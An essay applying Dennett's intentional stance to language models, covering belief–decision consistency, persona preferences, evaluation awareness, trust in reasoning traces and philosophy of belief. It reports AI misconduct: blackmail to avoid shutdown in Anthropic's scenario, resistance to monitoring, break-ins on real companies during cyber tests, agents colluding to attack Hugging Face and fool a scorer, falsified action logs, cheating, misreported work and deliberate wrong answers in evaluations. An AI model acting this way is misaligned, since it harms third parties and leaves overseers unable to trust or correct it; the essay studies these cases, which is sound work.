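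Arka Pal and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025). They tested whether models bet on events in the direction their stated beliefs suggested. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a model can state well-calibrated probabilities and still not act on them consistently. Probabilities are well calibrated when they match how often things happen, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

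Chacha Chen and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of inconsistency, which Smolin and Wilder cite as evidence that models' stated beliefs break the rules of probability. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasting systems commonly break such rules when they answer related questions separately. One such rule is that a candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from different conversations frequently conflict, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation.

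Differences between the models probably explain part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder gave weak and strong models the same questions. The weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described another way, but the strongest hardly showed this effect. Pal and colleagues' paper came out in 2025, before GPT-5.6, so repeating their bets with newer models might give a different result.

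The studies also measure different things, because a model's choices can contradict its stated beliefs and still be predictable. Suppose a model's stated probability for an event is 60%, but it turns down a bet on the event at two to one. The bet is worth taking at any probability above a third, so the choice contradicts the stated belief. But if the model always turns down such bets below 70% and accepts them above it, an observer who has seen it bet before can predict what it will do. She only goes wrong if she expects it to follow the odds in the prompt, as an ideal gambler would. As with the boy at the lemonade stand, it helps to know which mistake the agent usually makes. This is one reason the weaker models were harder to predict when Smolin and Wilder left a whole kind of question out of the fitting.

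A model can likewise break the rules of probability and still be predictable. The chance that a patient is ill should equal the average of the chance if he smokes and the chance if he doesn't, weighted by how likely he is to smoke. Yamin and colleagues ran a check of this kind and found that the models' figures were typically far from consistent. No model consistently did best on the check, and models whose choices fitted their stated beliefs did not necessarily do well on it. People's probabilities break these rules too, and we still predict one another's decisions. Chen's result is therefore compatible with Smolin and Wilder's.

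Smolin and Wilder, like Yamin and colleagues, tested whether a model's decision contained information missing from the belief attributed to the model. They found very little for capable models. But they had inferred the belief from all sixteen answers, including the decision itself, so their test was easier to pass than Yamin and colleagues' test, which relied on a single stated number.

On longer tasks, the evidence is thinner and more mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about taking on contracts were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose batches of candidates to test and then received the results. Their choices matched the beliefs that a second model read from their written reasoning. But *Why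 Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games revised their beliefs about an opponent less accurately as play went on.

There is also some evidence that a model can stick to its initial attitude. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled in the persona of a poor person, and its willingness to take risks showed almost no trend over the rounds. This is weaker evidence of a failure to learn, since the game may have given the model no reason to change its mind. Still, if we follow Dennett's rule and credit an agent with the truths that its experience has made available, we could easily credit a model with too much late in a long task. Even if the evidence is in the text, the instance may no longer be using it properly.

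### Which task will it choose?

Because Smolin and Wilder's prompts mostly specified the aim, we can learn much less from their results about aims than about beliefs. An observer cannot always infer a model's aim from its instructions. In a second paper from 2026, Yamin and colleagues looked for the preferences that would best explain a model's stated beliefs and decisions together. According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they found that models tended to fall back on their own preferences instead of faithfully adopting those the user specified. For instance, a model might know that a user minds false alarms more than missed cases and still raise the alarm too readily.

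Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether preferences inferred from some choices carry over to others. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete each time. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included mathematics, coding, fiction and harmful requests. From these choices they calculated a score for each task, with higher scores for tasks the model was more likely to choose.

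The researchers then used 4,000 of the tasks to fit a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's score from the model's internal activity just after it reads the task. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the fitting and predicted the scores of its tasks, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe given only a separate program's encoding of the text did worse, so the first probe was probably detecting more than the task's subject.

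The probe also tracked changes in the model's preferences. If a prompt began "you adore cheese", tasks about cheese rose in the probe's ranking, and the probe predicted the resulting changes in the model's choices very well. The researchers could also control Gemma's choices by adding the pattern the probe had found to the model's activity on one task and subtracting it on the other. This raised the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

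This is good evidence that a model's choices between tasks depend on something that works like a preference. However, choosing between two tasks on offer is a modest kind of aim. An observer who knows that a model prefers writing a story to writing a phishing email can predict which one it will pick, but not yet whether it would make any effort to avoid writing phishing emails later.

She also needs to know which persona is active. When Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to be evil, its preferences correlated with those of the usual assistant at −0.15, so assuming that the evil persona liked what the assistant liked would have been slightly worse than guessing. The probe, fitted only to the assistant, still predicted the evil persona's preferences from that persona's activity, with a correlation of 0.24. This correlation is weak, but it suggests that the two personas share some machinery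 for ranking tasks. The researchers found no clear signs of underlying preferences that stayed the same across all the personas.

### Opposite day

A conversation can change a model's apparent beliefs as thoroughly as a prompted persona can change its preferences. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used plain questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to find a pattern in Gemma 3's internal activity that separated true answers from false ones. They then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer accordingly. After a few examples, the pattern reversed, so false answers looked true by this measure.

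The obvious explanation is that the pattern had been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore found a second pattern that did not reverse on opposite day and tested it in two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The second pattern stayed much the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of conversation. For example, at the start of the conversation about consciousness, the model represented denying that it had conscious experiences as the more factual answer, but by the end it represented claiming to have them as more factual.

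Gemma had not produced either conversation, but replaying the text to it as though it had was enough to produce the effect. A science-fiction story labelled as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the results fit the idea of a model taking on a role that the conversation suggests. They also warn that a pattern which means "true" at the beginning of a conversation may not mean the same later on, so a reversal inside the model does not prove that a belief has reversed. The results suggest that an observer who wants to predict the next answer should update the model's notional world on the matters under discussion and leave most of the rest alone. Even in the chakra conversation, she should expect the model to say that sound cannot cross a vacuum.

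This makes it hard to tell when a model is lying. Suppose a chatbot tells one customer that a battery is safe and tells another, who has pasted in a forged recall notice, that it is dangerous. The battery is dangerous in the second instance's notional world, so both answers could be honest, though a person comparing the transcripts might conclude that the chatbot deceived one of the customers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that prompts sometimes seem to alter a model's beliefs in this way, so contradictions between a model's statements are a poor test of deception. They also find it unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character in a fictional scenario intends to deceive anyone or is just following instructions.

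Their advice is to vary the situation and see what happens. A dog that whines at the door, goes out and starts to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the simpler explanation looks better. Researchers can run this kind of test much more easily on language models than on dogs, because they can rerun the same conversation with one sentence changed. In the battery example, they could remove the recall notice and ask again.

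### Whose notional world?

If the battery is dangerous according to one instance and safe according to another, the observer has to decide whose view she is describing. Smolin and Wilder studied this kind of disagreement in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using thirty cases from each domain. They had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, such as how likely a player was to be a werewolf, then asked it for a probability five times from each piece. About half the variation among the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning they started from.

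That figure is a share of the variation and doesn't show how large the variation was. It is also rough, because it comes from two models and few cases. But a second experiment supported the same conclusion. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped somewhat to predict answers that followed another, since the weights and the case were the same. Answers that followed the same reasoning were generally better predictors, sometimes by a lot.

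On many questions, it hardly matters which instance of a model an observer asks. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same clear-cut questions many times and found that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, whereas models retrained on narrow tasks often did. An observer can safely attribute a belief such as "Paris is in France" to the model as a whole.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, survey several other candidates that philosophers have proposed for the believer. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) look for whatever an observer can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. They reject the model as a whole, because it behaves so differently in different conversations, and choose the instance. On their account, the instance desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve any goals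 that the prompt supplies.

David Chalmers (2025) prefers what he calls a thread, the whole series of model instances that handle a conversation in turn. A chatbot service may pass a conversation from one model to another partway through, and Beckmann and Butlin object that much can be lost in the handover. When researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found that it had begun to represent the word "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the next line. If another model took over halfway through that line, it would receive the words so far but not the plan, and might finish with "habit". An observer who treats the thread as one agent should therefore expect it to remember what is in the transcript, but not to carry out intentions missing from it.

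Beckmann and Butlin add the persona to the list, but they don't count every character a model can play as one. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model that a conversation has drawn more deeply into the character does not. They call the first a role, and reserve "persona" for a stable profile that affects what the model does across many subjects. One version of their view treats each stretch of a conversation with a single persona as a separate mind, and another treats all of a persona's appearances, in every conversation with that model, as one mind. They don't choose between these two candidates and the instance, and argue only that none of the three is easy to dismiss.

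The computer scientist Murray Shanahan doubts that there is one definite believer to find in a chatbot, which he describes as playing a role. He and two colleagues imagined a game of twenty questions in which the model's first reply is that it has thought of an object. There need not be any such object. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the model may name a different object that fits the same replies. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) turned this game into a formal test of whether a model sticks to a secret choice. If it doesn't, its notional world is one of McCarthy's partial worlds. That world may contain an animal larger than a cat without containing a dog or a horse, and an observer should not expect to find out which animal it was.

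The philosopher Keith Frankish sees a language model as playing a conversational game in which it aims to make suitable moves. If someone asks about trains, "The last train leaves at ten" is a good move, and the observer need not attribute any opinion about trains to the model. On this account, the notional world that matters most contains the conversation so far and what the other player seems to expect.

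### A request to delete the conversation

These accounts usually predict the same attempt, but we can construct cases where their predictions differ. Chalmers says people often write to him about a conscious being, which he calls Aura, that they believe has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. Suppose a user ends such a conversation by writing, "Please draft a letter asking the company to delete this conversation."

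An observer who goes by the model's usual conduct expects it to write the letter. An observer who follows Goldstein and Lederman expects the same, because the request is harmless and the instance was not instructed to be anyone but a helpful assistant. An observer who thinks she is dealing with the Aura persona expects resistance. Beckmann and Butlin report that when researchers trained a model on 600 short questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious, it also came to object to being monitored or shut down, so Aura might try to talk the user out of the letter.

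On Shanahan's account, the model will do what such a character would do, but the character isn't fully settled, because in some stories the machine begs to live and in others it accepts its end calmly. An observer should expect to see both if she reruns the request several times. On Frankish's account, she should look at what the user seems to want. If he seems to want an emotional farewell, he will probably get one, but if he says he is clearing out old files, he should get a tidy letter. A persona that wanted to go on existing would have a reason to resist in either case.

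The example is invented, but an observer could test it as Bennett proposed for animals, by changing one thing at a time. She could rerun the request, alter the user's tone, or make the same request in a new conversation. Some evidence favours attending to the persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which a conversation gradually drew a model into behaving like Aura, while its internal activity moved away from the pattern associated with the assistant. When the researchers held the activity close to that pattern, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

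Beckmann and Butlin ran an experiment on Qwen 3 32B. They left the text of an Aura conversation unchanged but shifted the activity the model had stored from its earlier replies back towards the assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times before the change, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and after the change it called itself a language model every time. An observer who had only the transcript could not have predicted this difference, because the text was the same in both conditions. The experiment covered only one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin describe the results as preliminary.

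If the user had asked for the same kind of letter at the start of a new conversation, all of these accounts would have predicted that the model would write it.

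## What does an AI system try to do when it mistakes its situation?

An office worker who takes a real fire for a drill may stop to finish an email before heading for the stairs. The alarm sounds the same either way, so to predict what he will do, a colleague needs to know whether he thinks the fire is real. Language models are often in a similar position, because companies test them in invented scenarios that imitate ordinary use. An instance may receive the same text in a test as in real use. When a model recognises, or says, that it is in a test, researchers call this evaluation awareness.

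### The same email in a test and at work

Suppose a model runs a company's email system and reads that a manager plans to shut the model down. If the model takes the situation to be real, its notional world contains a manager whom a threatening message could hurt. If it has the same instructions but takes the situation to be a test, its notional world contains an examiner who made up the manager and will see what the model does next.

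What it will try to do also depends on what it cares about. Take an invented agent for which threatening the manager would bring a benefit worth 1. It would lose c if it hurt a real person, and d if an examiner saw it make a threat. It thinks the probability that it is in a test is p, and that only tests have examiners. The threat then looks worth making when

1 > (1 − p) × c + p × d

Suppose the agent minds hurting people much more than displeasing examiners, so c is 3 and d is 0.5. When it is 90% sure that the situation is real, p is 0.1 and the right-hand side is 2.75, so it holds back. When it is 90% sure that it is in a test, the right-hand side is 0.75 and it makes the threat. If we swap c and d, the predictions reverse, and the agent holds back only when it thinks it is being tested.

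To predict whether a model will behave better or worse when it believes it is in a test, an observer therefore also needs to know what it thinks the test is for. In a test of hacking skill, the examiner rewards a break-in, so d is negative and the agent has an extra reason to attack. In a test of restraint, the same attack would count against it.

### Claude Opus 4 and the five o'clock shutdown

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that put sixteen models in a scenario much like this one. Each model played Alex, an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email. In the blackmail version, Alex learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to have Alex shut down. The researchers closed off less harmful options, for example by implying that Alex couldn't reach anyone who could overrule Kyle in time.

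In one experiment, researchers added a notice to Claude Opus 4's instructions stating that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and that it should work out which before going any further. They ran this 500 times and read the model's reasoning trace, the text that a model writes to itself before it acts. The trace described the situation as an evaluation in 64.8% of the runs and as real in 21.4%, and left the question open in the rest. The model resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of the "evaluation" runs (about 21 of 324) and 55.1% of the "real" runs (about 59 of 107).

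The model's statement about whether the scenario is real is very useful to someone who only wants to predict what the model will do. Across the 431 runs in which the model said the scenario was either real or a test, it blackmailed Kyle about 19% of the time. The rate was 55% when it said the scenario was real and 6.5% when it said the scenario was a test.

Anthropic's results do not show that the model blackmailed Kyle because it believed he was real. The researchers did not assign the model a belief in each run, so whatever led it to its conclusion may also have influenced how it treated Kyle. Suppose the model becomes absorbed in the story in some runs and stays detached in others. It blackmails Kyle in 60% of absorbed runs and 5% of detached runs, whatever it says about being in a test. If 90% of the runs in which it says "real" are absorbed, and only 3% of those in which it says "evaluation",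 the blackmail rates would be about 55% and 7%. These are almost exactly the rates that Anthropic found, but in this imaginary case changing what the model believed would not change what it did.

The researchers did control whether Alex faced a threat and whether its goal conflicted with the company's. When they removed both, no model blackmailed anyone, which is good evidence that the threat and the conflict caused the blackmail. They did not run a similar experiment on belief. Anthropic also warned that a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its action, so it could not be sure of its conclusions.

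Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when its goal also conflicted with the company's. With the notice, it blackmailed him much less often, even in runs where it concluded that the situation was real. Anthropic suggested that the model may normally just assume its situation is real, but if that were the whole explanation, it should have blackmailed Kyle about as often in those runs as it did without the notice. The notice may have raised a doubt that remained even after the model concluded that the situation was real.

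### Telling a model that it is in a test

To find out whether a model's belief about its situation affects what it does, researchers have to change the belief themselves, most easily by adding a sentence to the prompt and leaving everything else the same. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The note reduced the bias in almost all the models and made them more likely to mention that they were being tested.

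The effect can differ greatly between two versions of one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the blogger peralice reported on a task built to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, so it may have become better at spotting traps without becoming more honest. The comparison comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice called it very tentative.

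OpenAI researchers found that what a model thinks a test is measuring can matter more than whether it thinks it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The test checked whether an agent respected warnings it came across during a long task. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models said they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, depending on the model. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

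In some runs, the agent apparently mistook the exercise for a test of whether it could resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An agent that believes this has a reason to treat a genuine warning as a planted instruction and ignore it. Agents succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly inferred the purpose of the test, and in 22.8% of the runs in which they made this mistake.

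The agent had also formed its own beliefs in these runs, so the comparison has the same weakness as Anthropic's. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment as well. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the right objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it substantially. The invented agent would react similarly, because it cannot decide whether a threat is worthwhile without some idea of what the examiner wants.

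However, telling an agent that a test measures respect for warnings comes close to telling it to respect them, so the added sentence may have given it a new aim instead of a new view of its situation. Even a note about testing the model's behaviour could work as a hint to be careful. These experiments show that the added words affect what models do, but they are weaker evidence that the words work by changing what a model takes to be true.

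Evaluation awareness is now common. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Infobae, OpenAI says its models get better at detecting tests with each generation. The stronger ones notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, or obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain reaction. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may therefore look artificial to the next.

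Models also make the opposite mistake and take real use for a test. In real use, OpenAI's six models said they were in a test in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases. This probably does little harm most of the time, but a model with permission to attack anything in its test can do a great deal of damage if some of its targets are real.

### Real companies mistaken for part of an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three Claude models that made this mistake. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into another machine and retrieve hidden text. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found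 six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

All three models started with the same false belief and the same aim of finding the flag, but they reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real.

An internal research model broke into a company's application after failing to reach its intended target. It assumed that the machines it was attacking were simulated. Later it noticed that the application was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the application was real, and stopped.

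Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting a fictional company's computers to install it. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, although that was the correct year. When automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise. The package ran on fifteen real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had never heard of, and the model used credentials collected there to get further into the company's infrastructure.

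Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, it failed to reach the simulated company and attacked the real one instead, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

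The internal model is the clearest case of a mistaken belief, because its behaviour changed when its view of the situation did. The same explanation fits Mythos 5 fairly well, since it said at the outset that the attack would be wrong if the internet were real. But its reasons for thinking the internet was not real were poor, and they happened to let it carry on. Anthropic thought that a human participant would probably have realised the internet was real from the effort needed to publish the package, which included searching for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for one. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with the truths its experience has made available, so an observer who followed it might have expected Mythos 5 to stop.

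Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to explain. Anthropic concluded that when a model recognised a real system and kept going, it did so because it assumed that this was part of the challenge. But Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7 reasoned this way in only two of the four runs. In the other two, it may have disregarded what it had recognised, or it may have recognised that the target was real without recognising that it was off limits. Professional security testers routinely attack real systems with the owners' permission, and the instructions did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

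Anthropic, which was assessing its own models, cautioned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Its later assessment covered a fourth incident and found no others as serious. By then, it had signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed the incidents on false information the models had received and believed. That explains how all the attacks began, but not why Opus 4.7 continued.

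### An examiner that did not exist

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, also began in a cybersecurity test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Most were instances of an unreleased research model, and a few were GPT-5.6 Sol.

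OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examine the records at its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents knew they were in an evaluation but were wrong about how OpenAI would mark it. Many had tasks that could not be done in the permitted way. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

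The agents soon found an illegitimate way to produce the answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would examine the record of their work and disqualify answers obtained illegitimately. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

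Instead, they set out to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to find out how the scorer worked. Like a child hanging up a stocking for Santa Claus, they acted on a belief about somebody who did not exist. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' work. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions.

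The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They seem to have learned nothing there that would help them fool a scorer. Many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, so nobody knows what they would have tried next.

Soon after the attack, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have thought they were cheating. Later evidence suggests otherwise. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent as reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The investigators checked between ten and thirty transcripts and found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended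 part of its task. In the two Opus 4.7 runs, by contrast, the model decided that a real company must belong to the exercise.

The false belief about the scorer helps explain why the agents were interested in Hugging Face, but not why they ignored a limit that many of them had recognised. Most would have had little reason to go there if they had known how OpenAI would mark their work, though they would probably still have cheated by submitting the answers they had. Respecting the limit would have kept them away from Hugging Face whatever they believed about the scorer. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and that it should stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it regarded this as social engineering, and the agent that had suggested the email accepted the veto. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack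 accelerated took part in it.

An observer could have predicted some of this from the design stance. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing had become more common during the research model's training, partly because they sometimes earned a reward. An observer who knew this could have expected agents with impossible tasks to look for a way round them, without attributing to the agents any beliefs about a scorer. But she would have needed to know about those beliefs to see why the agents would want to search Hugging Face for information about marking.

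In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the software set-up and instructions from its programming product, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. Unauthorised break-ins fell to less than 1% of their rate under the more generic research instructions. Many of the agents in July already knew they were exceeding their limits, so the new instructions probably made the models give those limits more weight, as well as reminding them where the limits were. But OpenAI changed the set-up and the instructions together, so it is unclear which change reduced the break-ins.

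### How far to trust a reasoning trace

Almost everything in these accounts about what the models believed comes from their reasoning traces. Some evidence suggests that traces can reveal what produces an action. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied models that deliberately gave wrong answers in what they took to be an evaluation. The researchers replaced the reasoning behind a wrong answer with reasoning from an ordinary run to see whether the right answer returned. They concluded that the models had been choosing wrong answers through their written reasoning, so in such cases the trace helps cause the answer rather than just explaining it afterwards.

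The agents that attacked Hugging Face also wrote openly in their traces about deceiving the scorer. They seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even while they looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the ones they saw were small tests. An observer who trusted only the recorded actions would sometimes have been wrong about what an agent had done.

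Drawing conclusions from what a trace leaves out is much riskier. *Value Leakage* reports that the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 showed more evaluation awareness than summaries of them did, so a researcher who sees only summaries may miss it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguished internally between evaluation and deployment. A model may therefore register that it is in a test without mentioning it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A trace that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model takes its situation to be real.

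A model's description of its finished work can be even less reliable. At first, peralice found Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions so convincing that the automatic graders seemed to have wrongly flagged it for cheating. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, and that the differences affected what the solutions did.

Traces can also be too long for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

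Even a complete and honest-looking trace may leave open the most important question, which is whether the model believed what it wrote. When Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, it may have been stating a belief or giving itself an excuse. Either way, an observer should expect it to continue the attack. The two readings would predict different behavior if somebody interrupted the run and gave the model proof that the registry was real. If it had only been mistaken, it should stop, as the internal research model did, but if it had wanted an excuse, it would probably look for another one. Anthropic announced that it was discussing a review in which METR would be able to run the models itself, so METR could try this test.

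## Does successful prediction show that a system has beliefs and aims?

An observer can predict what Mythos 5 will do by supposing that it believes it is in a simulation, without deciding whether it really believes anything. Dennett thought that if such predictions work reliably across a wide range of behaviour, they settle that question. He claimed in *True Believers* that a believer is just a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. For such a system, believing that it is raining just means that the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief.

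Dennett's view is a form of interpretationism. He contrasted the idea that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can only guess at, with the idea that it is like having style, which depends on who is asking. His own view draws on both. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but if she takes it, how well her predictions turn out is not up to her.

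Dennett accepted that two interpretations of the same person might be about equally good, and better than any other, as can happen when somebody deceives himself. He thought that in such cases there was no further fact about which beliefs the person really had. A stronger realist would say that there is such a fact but that interpreters cannot discover it.

### Black squares and noisy dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained what he thought people detect when they attribute beliefs. He used a 900-dot picture of black squares, printed several times with different amounts of random error.

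Sending one of these pictures exactly by listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only 1% of the dots are wrong, describing the squares and then giving the exceptions is much shorter. By a standard formula from information theory, the exceptions take about 73 bits on average. If 25% are wrong, they take about 730 bits. At 50%, describing the squares doesn't help, because the picture is indistinguishable from random dots. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found it.

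Patterns in this sense can be stronger or weaker. Geometry Matters illustrates this with 65-kilobyte checkerboard images by Tyler Millhouse. A clean checkerboard compresses to 1 kilobyte, noisier ones compress to between 19 and 58 kilobytes, and the noisiest does not compress at all.

Dennett thought that beliefs and desires give a short description of what people do. His imagined Martians, who predict everything from physics alone, could calculate each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they might not notice that a different broker, dialling a different number and using different words, would have had the same effect on the market. An observer who says that the broker wants to buy the shares covers all these cases. She leaves out the finger movements, much as someone describing a pattern of squares leaves out the stray dots.

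The philosopher James McAllister notes that Dennett had another test for real patterns besides short description, called projectability. A pattern is projectable, roughly, if it also holds in cases the observer has not yet seen. A short description can fit every case seen so far and still fail this test.

### The thermostat and the codebreaker

If reliable prediction is enough, even a thermostat seems to have beliefs and aims. We can predict that it will turn on the boiler by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett was willing to say this, but he pointed out that these beliefs and desires have very little content. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If an engineer connected the same control mechanism to different equipment, it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. An observer can safely attribute to it only the belief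 that something or other is too high or too low.

Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. The new one has an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It has enough geographical information to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is told that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Nobody could use this machine to control the speed of a train, because most of what it does would make no sense there. Each new link to the world rules out some of the things its states could be about. Eventually only one interpretation works in practice, although others remain possible in principle. Dennett saw no single point at which the machine starts to have beliefs.

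In a note, Dennett credited McCarthy with making the same point by a comparison with codebreaking. A short coded message may have several sensible readings. For example, a three-letter word that begins and ends with the same letter could be "mum", "dad" or "pop". A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, but Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that about thirty letters of coded English are usually enough to leave only one readable message.

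The thermostat argument still faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because it works only if the interpreter already assumes that the machine is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of sensible behaviour could prove that a machine is intelligent. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side sounds sensible. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

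Block described a machine that converses by searching a list of replies its programmers worked out in advance. Crediting it with opinions about the weather or politics would help someone predict what it says, even though the programmers did all the thinking. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour and not just on the behaviour itself.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a list. Even if a person had only a thousand remarks to choose from at each of thirty turns, the list would need 10^90 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett made the related point in *True Believers* that designers often have to make a system's insides many times more complicated for it to deal with slightly more. He inferred that the brain, which is finite and quick, must have some compact and general way of representing things.

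Block answered that his machine only needs to be logically possible. A single possible exception is enough to refute the claim that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable as one. The machine is much less of a problem for an observer who treats successful prediction as evidence of belief. If a system can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, she can be confident that it is not using Block's list, because the list would not fit in the universe.

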